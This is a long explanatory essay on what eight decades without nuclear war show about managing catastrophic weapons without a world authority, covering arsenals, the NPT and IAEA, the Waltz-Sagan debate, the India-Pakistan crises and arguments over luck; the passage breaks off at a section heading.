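# The nuclear record as evidence on managing existential hazards without a central authority

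## Eight decades of nuclear weapons without a world authority

A single nuclear weapon can destroy a city. The United States built the first in 1945 and dropped two on Japan that August. The United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea now have nuclear weapons. There has never been a central protector, meaning a single authority able to stop anyone from building or using a catastrophic weapon. The world has had a decentralized order, in which several independent states hold the weapon or could build it and none can compel all the others. No state has attacked another with a nuclear weapon since 9 August 1945. Historians, strategists and philosophers draw very different conclusions from that record about how well independent states can manage a technology that could destroy civilization.

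### What the weapons do, and how fast they arrive

A fission bomb splits heavy nuclei of uranium or plutonium. Each split frees neutrons that split more nuclei, in a chain reaction that lasts about a millionth of a second. The Hiroshima bomb had the force of roughly 15,000 tons of TNT (15 kilotons), according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington policy group. A thermonuclear weapon, or hydrogen bomb, uses a fission explosion to set off the fusion of light nuclei, and designers can make it far more powerful. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) described the hydrogen bombs of the early 1950s as roughly 1,000 times as powerful as fission weapons. The largest device ever tested, by the Soviet Union in 1961, yielded more than 50 megatons (50 million tons of TNT), according to Scientific American. Most weapons in service are much smaller. In his survey *Nuclear War as a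 Global Catastrophic Risk* (2019), the physicist James Scouras describes many of today's weapons as about ten times as destructive as the bombs of 1945.

Missiles changed the danger as much as higher explosive yields did. An intercontinental ballistic missile flies from one superpower to the other in about half an hour and cannot be recalled, whereas a bomber needed hours and its commanders could call it back. Detecting a missile launch and checking the warning use up part of that half hour, leaving a leader minutes to decide. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, the annual survey of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), cite a US Defense Department assessment that China's satellites can spot a missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command center within three to four minutes. Russia and the United States wait for two independent detection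 methods to agree before they authorize retaliation.

The pressure to decide quickly comes from deterrence, which means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect unacceptable retaliation. The threat isn't credible if a surprise attack could destroy the forces that would carry it out, so nuclear-armed states seek a second-strike capability. This means forces that can survive such an attack and still retaliate, typically missiles on submarines at sea. A government that doubts its forces would survive has a reason to launch on warning, before the incoming missiles land, so a false warning could prompt it to launch. False warnings account for several of the incidents that writers on the subject call near misses, which could have led to a nuclear explosion or nuclear war but did not. How close any of them came is disputed.

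### From one arsenal to nine

An estimated 74,000 people had died at Nagasaki alone by the end of 1945, according to the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN). The American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted four years. The test dates below come from the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*. The warhead estimates include retired weapons awaiting dismantlement and come from *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), which the Federation of American Scientists has since updated for 2026.

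| State | First test | Warheads, start of 2026 | Position under the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16 July 1945 | 5,042 | Recognized nuclear-weapon state |
| Soviet Union, now Russia | 29 August 1949 | 5,420 | Recognized nuclear-weapon state |
| United Kingdom | 3 October 1952 | 225 | Recognized nuclear-weapon state |
| France | 13 February 1960 | 370 | Recognized nuclear-weapon state |
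| China | 16 October 1964 | 620 | Recognized nuclear-weapon state |
| India | 18 May 1974 | 190 | Never joined |
| Pakistan | 28 May 1998 | 170 | Never joined |
| North Korea | 9 October 2006 | 60 | Announced withdrawal in 2003 |
| Israel | None acknowledged | 90 | Never joined |

Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons. Independent experts suspect that it tested one in 1979 with South African help, in the Vela incident, but no government or international body has confirmed this. The other eight nuclear-armed states have together carried out more than 2,000 tests. The most recent recorded test was North Korea's in September 2017.

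Other states gave up their weapons or stopped before building any. South Africa secretly built a few and then dismantled them. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine inherited Soviet weapons in 1991 and returned them to Russia. The Arms Control Association's country-by-country guide, *Nuclear Weapons*, also lists Argentina, Brazil, South Korea, Sweden, Australia and Taiwan among those that once pursued weapons programs. Nuclear weapons have spread much more slowly than forecasters predicted decades ago, when they expected dozens of nuclear-armed states.

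The United States had about 200 nuclear weapons in 1949. By the Carnegie Endowment's figures, its stockpile peaked at 31,700 in 1966 and the Soviet stockpile at more than 40,700 in 1986. The world total reached about 70,300 that year and has since fallen by more than four fifths. Kristensen and colleagues note that most of the drop came in the 1990s. The United States and the Soviet Union or Russia made about 97 percent of the roughly 125,000 warheads built between 1945 and 2013, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945-2013* (2013).

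In January 2026 there were an estimated 12,187 nuclear weapons in the world. Kristensen and Korda count 9,745 of these in military stockpiles, including 4,012 deployed with missiles and aircraft. Between 2,100 and 2,200 are on ballistic missiles at high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. The total is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired weapons. The number available for use rose by about 130 in a year, partly because Kristensen and Korda revised their estimate for Russia. New START, the treaty that capped deployed American and Russian strategic warheads, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

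### What the institutions can compel

The UN General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, set up a commission to work toward eliminating atomic weapons. The commission received plans for international control that year, but none took effect. The institutions that exist today have narrower powers.

The UN Security Council has the most formal authority. It can issue orders that bind every member state, impose sanctions and authorize force. But the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear-armed (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) each hold a veto, so the Council cannot compel any of them or any state that one of them protects.

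The United States and the Soviet Union led the negotiation of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. Parties without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the five recognized nuclear-weapon states promise to pursue disarmament, with no deadline. The treaty now has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*. It binds only states that join, and a party may leave on three months' notice if it judges that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The other parties have never legally recognized its withdrawal.

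A newer treaty, adopted in 2017, bans nuclear weapons outright. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined it, as Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban faces first test of progress amid rising risks* (2026) noted when the treaty's first review conference opened on 30 November.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna checks compliance with the NPT. Its inspections, called safeguards, are meant to verify that nobody diverts civilian nuclear material to weapons. Inspectors measure and account for declared material, but they cannot force their way into a site. If a state refuses them, the agency's 35-nation board can find it in breach and report it to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action.

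The IAEA's board has reported Iran to the UN Security Council twice. After the first report, in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear work and imposed sanctions when it refused. Those measures lapsed under a deal in 2015 and returned in 2025 after the deal collapsed. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and Tehran suspended cooperation with the IAEA. On 9 September 2026 the board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran again. Russia and China voted against, and *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (Arms Control Association, 2026) calls Council action unlikely for that reason.

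In October the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, appeared before the Council and urged Iran to grant access, which he called its legal obligation (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). As of 19 November, inspectors had still not entered the bombed sites. Iran also had not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, Reuters, 2026). Iranian officials say that the bombing has made safe access impossible and that inspections must be part of a wider settlement.

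The quarrel also caused the five-yearly review of the NPT to fail in 2026. The parties could not agree on a paragraph about Iran's breaches, and Russia, China and Iran then blocked even a procedural agreement on improving future reviews, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). The treaty has near-universal membership and inspectors who can detect a refusal to comply, but the Security Council can punish one only if none of its five permanent members vetoes the action. In Iran's case, two states decided on their own to use force, in strikes that the Arms Control Association calls illegal.

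### One history and four readings of it

There has been no nuclear war since 1945, where a nuclear war means an attack with nuclear weapons by one state on another, and a full-scale one is between states with large arsenals. What this single history can show about a decentralized order depends on how likely such a war was all along and why none happened. The record is more reassuring if the peace rested on something durable than if it rested on circumstances that are now gone.

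The annual hazard of nuclear war is the probability that it occurs in a given year if it has not occurred before. If that hazard had been constant at 1 in 1,000, the chance of eighty years without nuclear war would have been 0.999^80, or about 92 percent. At 1 in 100 it would have been about 45 percent, and at 1 in 20 less than 2 percent. That record is therefore strong evidence against a hazard as high as 1 in 20, but it does little to distinguish 1 in 100 from 1 in 1,000. Over the next century, a hazard of 1 in 100 would mean a 63 percent chance of nuclear war, compared with roughly 10 percent at 1 in 1,000. Scouras points out that even a very low annual likelihood adds up to near certainty over enough years if it never declines.

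An existential catastrophe means human extinction or a collapse from which civilization never recovers. Scouras holds that nuclear war would not be an existential catastrophe, even though it could kill billions of people, but others dispute this.

Four readings of the record recur in the literature. Many strategists hold that deterrence among independent states works, because no sane leader would attack a country that can destroy his own in return. Others think the world has been lucky, and that one or more of the nuclear alarms could easily have ended in war. Some historians and political scientists credit a few leading states, above all the two superpowers, with keeping the bomb from spreading and restraining their allies. And since 1945 some scientists, philosophers and statesmen have argued that only a world authority could remove the danger, and that without one disaster is only delayed.

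In the early years of the nuclear age, some American officials and intellectuals proposed preventive war, a war started to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. It differs from a preemptive attack, which targets an enemy believed to be about to strike.

People in all four camps cite the same facts. Believers in deterrence expected the absence of war, but someone who puts the annual hazard at 1 in 100 is hardly surprised by it either, and advocates of a world authority need not have expected the disaster within eighty years. Readers also interpret the alarms differently. Each time, the people in charge stopped short of firing, which some see as caution under extreme stakes and others as a long run of luck. Nine nuclear-armed states is far fewer than the dozens once forecast, and those who credit the superpowers claim this as their success. It is also eight more than in 1948, and no world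 body stopped any of the eight. These facts are all outcomes, but the camps disagree about causes and odds, including what would have happened with a different officer on duty or a different president, and a single run of history does not show that.

Even the people who handled the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 disagreed about how likely it was to lead to war. Soon afterwards, President Kennedy told his aide Ted Sorensen that he had put the chance of the Soviets going to war at between one in three and even. Twenty-six years after the crisis, McGeorge Bundy, who had been his national security adviser, put the risk at up to 1 in 100. Neither man knew, when he gave his figure, that a Soviet submarine had come close to firing a nuclear torpedo. Scouras thinks that one could still argue for either estimate, even with what historians have learned since.

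## The view that deterrence among independent states works

Believers in deterrence think the Cuban missile crisis ended the way such crises should. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz asked why Kennedy or Khrushchev would have fought when neither could win much and both might lose everything. He thought the same reasoning would restrain almost any government, including weak and reckless ones, and concluded that a slow spread of nuclear weapons would make the world more peaceful.

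### Waltz's argument

Waltz starts from the premise that states must protect themselves because no world authority will. They go to war more readily when they expect to win with bearable losses, and before 1945 those expectations were often wrong. In 1914 Germany and France both hoped for victory even though they thought their forces were evenly matched. In 1941 Japan attacked the United States on the chance that a series of unlikely events would let it keep its conquests. Leaders could take such gambles because they expected any defeat to be distant and the damage limited.

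Nuclear weapons remove that expectation, because a state can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. A leader only has to ask whether he would lose one city or ten, rather than predict how a campaign would go. Waltz thinks anyone facing that question stops weighing the risks of war and looks for a way to avoid it.

A small arsenal is enough to deter an attack. To disarm even a minor nuclear power, an attacker must know how many warheads it has and where they all are, and be sure that nobody will move or fire them first. In 1962 the US Tactical Air Command promised to destroy 90 percent of the Soviet missiles in Cuba but would not guarantee the rest. Waltz suggests that a poor state could deploy ten real weapons and ten dummies and let its rivals guess which are real. A deterrent force must meet three conditions. Part of it must appear able to survive an attack, it must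 not depend on firing early in response to what may be a false alarm, and it must be secure against accidental or unauthorized use. Waltz believes that any state capable of building the weapons can meet these conditions and has every incentive to do so.

An old objection is that retaliation would be pointless once deterrence had failed, since it would save nobody and might bring more warheads in return. An attacker might therefore assume that the victim would hold back. Waltz replies that nobody would risk his cities on that assumption. A state can sensibly start a conventional war if it will probably succeed, but it would have to be certain of success before attacking a nuclear-armed state. The defender also usually cares more about keeping its territory than the attacker cares about taking it, which makes the defender's threat easier to believe.

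Waltz argues that deterrence works even when rulers are unwise, as long as they fear catastrophe. His examples are Idi Amin of Uganda and Muammar Qaddafi of Libya, who both talked wildly but became cautious when foreign force might have removed them from power. He thinks nuclear weapons would almost surely have deterred even Hitler in the 1930s. Because new nuclear states would still need time to learn the limits the weapons impose, Waltz favors a gradual spread and opposes a rapid one.

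Waltz accepted that deterrence does not cover disputed territory, because nobody believes that a state would commit suicide to hold it. He also accepted that somebody might use a nuclear weapon one day, but he expected leaders to stop after a few explosions, and he did not expect a war between small nuclear powers to draw in the superpowers. No nuclear war has tested either expectation. In *Nuclear myths and political realities* (1990), he again rejected the belief that a breakdown of deterrence would mean Armageddon.

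Waltz's best-known opponent, Scott Sagan, argued in their book-length debate, *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, that more nuclear states would make the world less stable. Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate unfair because Sagan has to be right only once, while Waltz has to be right every time.

### The nuclear revolution and the long peace

In 1981 Waltz attributed the peace between the great powers partly to nuclear weapons and partly to bipolarity, the division of power between two states that each knew whom to watch. The historian John Lewis Gaddis also listed several causes in *The Long Peace* (1986), the essay that gave the period its usual name. Besides deterrence, he noted that the superpowers were far apart and depended little on each other economically. Spy satellites made it harder to prepare a surprise attack unseen. The two governments had also developed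 unwritten rules, such as respecting each other's spheres of influence and keeping their own troops from fighting each other.

Bipolarity ended with the Soviet collapse in 1991, and great powers have still not gone to war with each other. That strengthens the case that nuclear weapons caused the peace, but it also supports any other explanation that does not depend on the Cold War. Statisticians disagree about whether a peace this long is unusual.

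Robert Jervis, another American political scientist, argued in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989) that once two states both have a second-strike capability, neither can win a war against the other, however large its forces. This condition is more demanding than Waltz's, which required only a reasonable fear that some warheads might survive. According to *Just Like Yesterday?*, a review essay on the theory and its critics, arms races should then become pointless, because extra weapons cannot bring victory, and allies and strategic territory should matter less. The side that cares more should prevail in a crisis, and that is usually the side defending what it already has, so states should learn that starting a crisis rarely benefits them.

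### Two rival explanations

Nina Tannenwald, in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), argued that leaders came to see the use of nuclear weapons as morally out of bounds. John Mueller, in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), argued that developed countries were giving up major war regardless of nuclear weapons, because the Second World War had shown them how destructive even conventional war could be and its victors were content with what they had. He compared nuclear war to a jump from the fiftieth floor and conventional war to a jump from the fifth, since anyone who finds life tolerable avoids both, even though the higher jump is worse.

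If fear of retaliation keeps the peace, states should be careful only with opponents who can retaliate or have a protector that can. A taboo should also restrain them against the defenseless, even when a nuclear strike would be useful. Tannenwald's evidence is American restraint in Korea, in Vietnam and against Iraq in 1991. Deterrence may explain some of it, since the Soviet Union backed North Korea and North Vietnam. No nuclear power was likely to retaliate for Iraq, but the United States was winning that war easily without nuclear weapons, so it had little reason to use them.

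Mueller's account implies that the great powers would have stayed at peace even without nuclear weapons, but nobody can test that. It also predicts that developed states will avoid large conventional wars against opponents without nuclear weapons, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 counts against that prediction. The war fits deterrence theory better, because Russia attacked a state that had no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed ally bound to defend it, while American and Russian leaders took care not to fight each other.

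Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino surveyed Americans to test the nuclear taboo in *Atomic Aversion* (2013). They asked whether the United States should use nuclear or conventional weapons to destroy an al-Qaeda nuclear weapons laboratory in Syria. About a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear strike when both were equally likely to work, and about half did when the conventional strike was only half as likely to work. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Sagan and Valentino described a war in which an invasion of Iran would kill 20,000 American soldiers. Close to 60 percent of respondents would have approved of a nuclear strike on an Iranian city instead, even if it killed two million civilians.

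A strong taboo should not give way so easily to military advantage. The surveys therefore weaken Tannenwald's claim that public revulsion helped to restrain leaders. They do not refute her account of the leaders themselves, because her case studies concern presidents and their advisers, who would have to give the order and answer for it.

### Fighting under the nuclear shadow

Successful deterrence might make smaller wars more likely. If two states are both sure that neither will start a full-scale nuclear war, each can attack the other in limited ways and expect the fighting to stay limited. This is the stability-instability paradox, usually credited to the American political scientist Glenn Snyder, who thought these limited wars could include conventional war and even limited nuclear strikes. Jervis answered that a small war can escalate even if nobody wants it to, so prudent leaders will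 avoid small wars too. His answer depends on leaders' imperfect control over events, because they could fight limited wars safely if they were certain they could stop wherever they chose.

India and Pakistan provide the best test of this view. Since both detonated nuclear devices in May 1998, they have twice fought each other on a larger scale than any other pair of nuclear-armed states, except perhaps the Soviet Union and China in 1969.

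In the spring of 1999, Pakistani soldiers crossed the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir between India and Pakistan, and occupied heights near Kargil that overlook a vital Indian supply road. Pakistan claimed that they were Kashmiri militants. India fought back with troops and aircraft, but ordered the aircraft not to cross the line. In *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*, the former Indian diplomat Rakesh Sood (2026) finds little open nuclear signaling. Pakistan's foreign secretary said on 30 May that his country would not hesitate to use "any weapon in our arsenal", but two days later a spokesman denied that he had meant nuclear weapons. Bruce Riedel, then a White House official, later wrote that American intelligence had detected Pakistani preparations to deploy nuclear weapons. India denied having moved any of its own, as did Pakistan's army chief. By July Pakistan was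 losing. President Clinton refused to help and told Pakistan's prime minister to withdraw. The fighting ended on 26 July.

The Correlates of War dataset, which many political scientists use, lists Kargil as the only war between two nuclear-armed states. The war is consistent with Waltz's theory, since Kashmir is the kind of disputed territory he exempted. But disputed territory is also where nuclear-armed neighbors are most likely to fight, so the exemption makes the theory much less reassuring. *Just Like Yesterday?* attributes Pakistan's retreat mainly to military failure and diplomatic isolation. It cites nuclear fear as a factor in India's decision not to widen the war.

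The fighting of May 2025 is harder to treat as an exception, because much of it took place over territory that nobody disputes. On 22 April gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, a tourist spot in Indian-administered Kashmir, and India blamed Pakistan. *Four Days in May*, a 2025 Stimson Center paper by the political scientist Christopher Clary, reconstructs what followed.

- **7 May:** India struck nine sites that it linked to terrorist groups, including two deep in Pakistan's Punjab province, and avoided military targets. Pakistan apparently shot down several Indian aircraft, perhaps four.
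- **8 and 9 May:** The two sides attacked each other with drones, and India hit Pakistani air defense radars. Pakistan publicly denied having sent drones, so many Pakistanis took India's replies for fresh aggression.
- **Night of 9 to 10 May:** India attacked at least eleven military sites, most of them air bases. One base was little more than a kilometer from the offices that handle Pakistan's nuclear planning. Pakistan fired conventionally armed ballistic missiles at India for the first time.

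Fewer than 200 people died in the conflict. American officials at first stayed out of it. On 9 May, after receiving what CNN called alarming intelligence, Vice President Vance telephoned Prime Minister Modi to warn of a dramatic escalation. Secretary of State Rubio then apparently got the Pakistani army chief to agree to seek a ceasefire, and senior officers from the two armies agreed to one by hotline on the afternoon of 10 May. India insists that the two sides reached the ceasefire without American involvement.

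The clearest nuclear signal came that morning, when Pakistan's military announced a meeting of the National Command Authority, which controls the country's nuclear weapons. Within about three hours, the defense minister denied that a meeting was scheduled. BBC's *How real is the risk of nuclear war between India and Pakistan?* (2025) calls the announcement a calculated reminder of Pakistan's nuclear capability. Sood links the US government's change of mind to reports of the meeting, but according to the Stimson Center's chronology, Vance had called Modi about ten hours before the announcement. What alarmed the Americans is unknown. They may have seen preparations to launch conventional missiles, or a change in the readiness of Pakistan's nuclear forces.

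The restraint on both sides fits Waltz's view. No piloted aircraft crossed the border, no army tried to take territory, and both governments stopped although either could have found a reason to continue. But Waltz also expected nuclear weapons to protect a state's undisputed territory, and India struck deeper into Pakistani Punjab than at any time since the 1971 war, long before either country had nuclear weapons. India's retaliation has also grown with each crisis, from ground raids just across the Line of Control in 2016 to an air strike beyond Kashmir in 2019 and missile strikes on air bases in 2025. In August 2025 Pakistan announced a new rocket force, which The Week's *A year after Operation Sindoor* (2026) interprets as making more room for conventional war. All this is close to what the stability-instability paradox predicts. Sood considers leaders on both sides skilled at containing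 escalation, but he doubts that they can find a face-saving way out without an outside power's help.

### Rivals that keep competing

Four recent books argue that nuclear-armed states do not behave as Jervis's theory implies they should. They are Mark Bell's *Nuclear Reactions* (2021), Francis Gavin's *Nuclear Weapons and American Grand Strategy* (2020), Brendan Green's *The Revolution That Failed* (2020), and Keir Lieber and Daryl Press's *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020). If nobody can win a nuclear war, the superpowers had little reason to build tens of thousands of warheads. Waltz blamed the excess on folly and misguided plans for fighting nuclear wars, but the four books contend that governments had sound strategic reasons to compete.

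A second-strike capability may not last. Green argues, as do Lieber and Press, that the survivability of arsenals rose and fell during the Cold War, and Lieber and Press add that better sensors, more accurate missiles and artificial intelligence are now eroding it. Lieber and Press also dispute Waltz's claim that a few warheads suffice. They argue that a small arsenal may deter an attack in peacetime, but that once a war begins the enemy has both a motive and an opportunity to destroy it first. Green shows from declassified documents that Presidents Nixon, Ford and Carter used arms control talks to seek an advantage over the Soviet Union. Gavin argues that Washington opposes the spread of the bomb because other states' deterrents limit its freedom of action. Bell argues that nuclear weapons free states to pursue ambitions they already had, and he thinks that Pakistan's arsenal emboldened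 it before Kargil.

These critics all concede that major war between nuclear-armed states has become less likely. *Just Like Yesterday?* points out that they do little to explain why, and that a theory so wrong about arms races and crises might also be wrong about peace. Like Jervis, the paper defends the theory's central claim by pointing to the fear of losing control. In peacetime, leaders know little about how their forces operate. As war approaches, they find out and draw back. In 1962, for example, Kennedy learned that an American spy plane had strayed into Soviet airspace.

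Green objects that if weapons might go off against leaders' wishes in a crisis, they might do so in peacetime too. The essay answers that the danger is low while forces are at rest and rises as governments ready them, which is also when leaders pay the most attention. The essay adds that the pressure to compete is uneven. Britain and France have kept modest arsenals, much as Waltz expected, while the United States has taken on unusually wide commitments to allies. Mobile missiles also remain hard to find, even with modern sensors. This defense attributes the peace to a danger that must be real to deter, so its appeal depends on how large that danger has been.

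## The view that the world has been lucky

People who think the world has been lucky since 1945 believe that the danger was large and that leaders controlled much less of it than deterrence theory assumes. This view does not require anyone to have been reckless. Scott Sagan, Waltz's opponent in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, grants that leaders intend to behave rationally. He has doubts about the military organizations that guard the weapons, watch for attacks and write the war plans, because a president can act only through them.

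### Sagan's case against Waltz

Waltz expects new nuclear states to protect their weapons from attack and accident because they have every incentive to. Sagan thinks this confuses what a rational state should do with what a real one will do. He also points out that deterrence can begin to work only if no state starts a preventive war while a rival is still building its arsenal.

He draws on research into large organizations, from hospitals to factories. Their members cannot think each decision through afresh, so they follow routines. They often settle for the first option that is good enough, and look for problems where they have found them before. They also compete with each other. Officers in a military service or command protect its budget and independence, and can act sensibly for their unit while leaving the country less safe.

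Missile submarines, for example, have been the least vulnerable American nuclear forces for decades, yet the Navy's leaders did not want them. Senior officers feared for the budgets of their traditional programs, and submariners thought that submarines existed to sink ships. Supporters of the program had to win the backing of a committee of civilian outsiders. The Soviet navy sent many messages unencrypted over an undersea cable serving its Pacific missile submarine base, and marked the cable's location with a sign telling fishermen not to anchor there. The Americans tapped the cable and used what they learned to trail the submarines. The Soviet General Staff kept using the cable until a spy revealed the operation.

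These cases count against Waltz's belief that any state able to build nuclear weapons will also manage to protect them, but less against his belief that a few weapons are enough to deter. China tested its first bomb in 1964 and, by Sagan's own dating, had no dependable second-strike capability until the early 1980s, but nobody attacked it in the meantime.

Sagan expects new nuclear states to have more trouble than the superpowers did. Many have powerful militaries and weak civilian control, and they often border their enemies, which leaves little time to check a warning. They may also give junior commanders authority to launch, for fear that an enemy will kill the leadership first. Saddam Hussein did this with chemical and biological weapons in the Gulf War. He told certain officers to fire them at Israel if they believed a nuclear weapon had hit Baghdad, and they could treat losing contact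 with the capital as evidence. On 28 January 1991, American bombs set off an ammunition bunker near Basra, and the blast was so large that the Soviets and the Israelis both contacted Washington, suspecting a nuclear explosion. Iraqi officers who suspected the same and had lost contact with Baghdad might have fired.

After India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, Sagan warned that the new nuclear states' good safety record would probably not last. No accidental nuclear explosion has occurred since, which is some evidence against him, though he gave no date and was predicting a risk that builds up over time.

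### How safety devices can cause accidents

Sagan's account of accidents relies on *Normal Accidents* (1984), by the American sociologist Charles Perrow. Perrow identified two features that make a technical system prone to disaster. One is complex interaction, where the parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot easily follow. The other is tight coupling, where each step follows quickly from the last, in a fixed order and with little slack. Complex interaction produces unforeseen faults, and tight coupling lets them spread before anyone can step in. Perrow concluded that a system with both features will eventually have a serious accident, however careful its staff. He called such accidents normal because they arise from the way the system works, even if they are rare.

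Large nuclear arsenals have both features. Sagan points out that the coupling is deliberate, since forces that must retaliate promptly cannot have much slack.

A rival school, high reliability theory, holds that organizations can run dangerous technology almost without accidents if they have backup devices, learn from their mistakes, and maintain strict training and discipline. If each of four safety devices fails one time in ten and the failures are independent, all four will fail together only once in 10,000 accidents. But if a fire disables all four at once in one accident out of a hundred, the risk is about 1 in 100, and a fifth device that the same fire would destroy hardly reduces it. Each new device also makes the system harder to understand.

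The American radar station at Thule in Greenland shows how a backup can create a new danger. The station was there to detect Soviet missiles, but if it went silent, commanders would not know whether the Soviets had destroyed it or a communications line had failed. The air defense command therefore installed sensors at the base to report a nuclear explosion. The Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, wanted its own check and kept a B-52 circling overhead. The plane carried thermonuclear bombs because it was part of the airborne alert force. According to Sagan, nobody at headquarters considered that it might crash and its bombs explode, which would have looked like confirmation of a Soviet attack. *The Missiles of 1962* (Katzenstein, 2025) recounts that a B-52 with four bombs did crash near the base in January 1968, but without a nuclear explosion. Civilian officials ended the airborne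 alert that year, but the Strategic Air Command went on planning to send armed bombers over Thule in future crises.

Learning from mistakes is difficult when people have reasons to hide them. Commanders would rather blame an operator than a procedure, because firing someone is easier than redesigning the system and clears those higher up of blame. Operators know this, so they keep quiet about mistakes. During the Cuban missile crisis, officers at a Montana base rigged their missiles so they could launch them on their own, and someone later altered the evidence to keep higher authorities from finding out. Sagan found that the military did not change the relevant procedures after this or two other dangerous incidents in the same crisis. Strict discipline can make this worse if it teaches people to protect the organization's reputation.

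Katzenstein notes that Sagan found strong evidence for both theories but chose Perrow's because the organizations resisted learning from their own errors. A drawback of Perrow's theory is that it implies an accident will come but gives no rate, so neither the past eighty years without an accidental nuclear war nor another eighty would contradict it.

### What counts as luck

Several people who took part in the missile crisis put its outcome down to luck, but they meant different things by it. *Martin J. Sherwin gives a reinterpretation of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2020) quotes Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who advised Kennedy, as crediting "plain dumb luck". Acheson had wanted to bomb the missile sites, and he thought Kennedy's blockade was a poor choice that happened to turn out well.

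*Luck in war* (Hatfield, 2013) opens with a remark by Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defense, that "we lucked out, absolutely lucked out, on both sides". McNamara was more troubled by what the White House had not known. At a conference in Havana in 1992, he learned that 40,000 Soviet troops had been in Cuba, four times the American estimate, and that the local commander had controlled short-range nuclear weapons for several days. He told the conference that an American invasion would have led to nuclear war with 99 percent probability, though Katzenstein remarks that such precision was impossible.

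Benoît Pelopidas, a political scientist at Sciences Po in Paris, has tried to define luck more strictly in *The unbearable lightness of luck* (Pelopidas, 2017) and *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)* (Pelopidas, 2020). He counts the avoidance of a nuclear explosion as lucky if it did not depend on the controls meant to prevent one, or if it happened because those controls failed. The controls include locks on the weapons, rules for handling warnings, and the chain of command.

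Pelopidas judges whether a good outcome was lucky by its cause, whatever the odds were. If a commander's order to fire never arrives because the radio is broken, the escape is lucky, even if the radio was always broken and the order had no chance of getting through. If a safety catch that works only one time in ten prevents an accident, most people would call that lucky, but by Pelopidas's definition it was not, because the control worked.

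Acheson's complaint falls outside the definition, because Kennedy and Khrushchev both chose to avoid war and their choices had the intended effect. McNamara's case is harder to classify. Kennedy exercised the control a president should when he rejected his generals' advice to attack Cuba, but he did so without knowing what an invasion force would have met. Sherwin credits both luck and the decisions of Kennedy and Khrushchev. According to the review essay *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, recent histories tend to treat the crisis as both a matter of luck and a near-catastrophe.

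### The robustness reply

Critics answer that a system that has failed safely dozens of times is probably safe. Weiner describes this view in *The Ethics of Choosing Deterrence* before rejecting it. Its holders expect calm judgment to prevail, technical safeguards to work, and leaders who are unsure to hold their fire. The French analyst Bruno Tertrais (2017) defends a version of it in *"On the brink"—really?*. After examining 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents, he concluded that the people in charge had almost always been careful and that luck was not the explanation.

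Michael Krepon, a cofounder of the Stimson Center, gave luck only part of the credit for the nuclear record. In *Why No Mushroom Clouds?* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019), he reviewed the worst accidents and asked, "Does every roll of the dice come up seven?" He thought that deterrence, diplomacy and a sense of common humanity also explained part of the record, but not all of it.

The strength of the evidence from safe outcomes depends on how the danger was distributed across the episodes. If each of Tertrais's 49 episodes had carried an independent 1 in 10 chance of a nuclear explosion or war, the chance of getting through all of them would have been 0.9^49, or less than 1 percent. Unless the world has been extraordinarily lucky, then, the episodes cannot all have been that dangerous. At 1 in 50 each, the chance would have been 37 percent. If two had each carried a 1 in 3 chance and the rest none,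 it would have been 44 percent. A long list of safe outcomes is therefore good evidence that the typical alarm was not very dangerous, but weak evidence about the worst two or three, which most worry those who think the world has been lucky. The count also leaves out any possible history in which an alarm led to a war that left nobody to compile it.

Critics also object that anyone can call any good outcome lucky, for example by saying it was lucky that a safety switch held or that an officer who hesitated was on duty. But believers in deterrence can explain away any scare just as easily. Ward Wilson, writing in Arms Control Wonk (2013), imagines them saying of 1962 that deterrence may have bent but did not break. The historian Francis Gavin thinks that Americans have exaggerated many nuclear dangers, but in *How Dangerous?* (Gavin, 2020) he argues that nobody really knows why there has been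 no thermonuclear war, because it is harder to explain why something did not happen than why something did. Historians still disagree even about what caused the First World War, despite having millions of pages of documents.

Pelopidas's definition at least lets someone refute a claim of luck in a particular case by showing that a control worked and that the outcome depended on it.

### Telling robustness from luck

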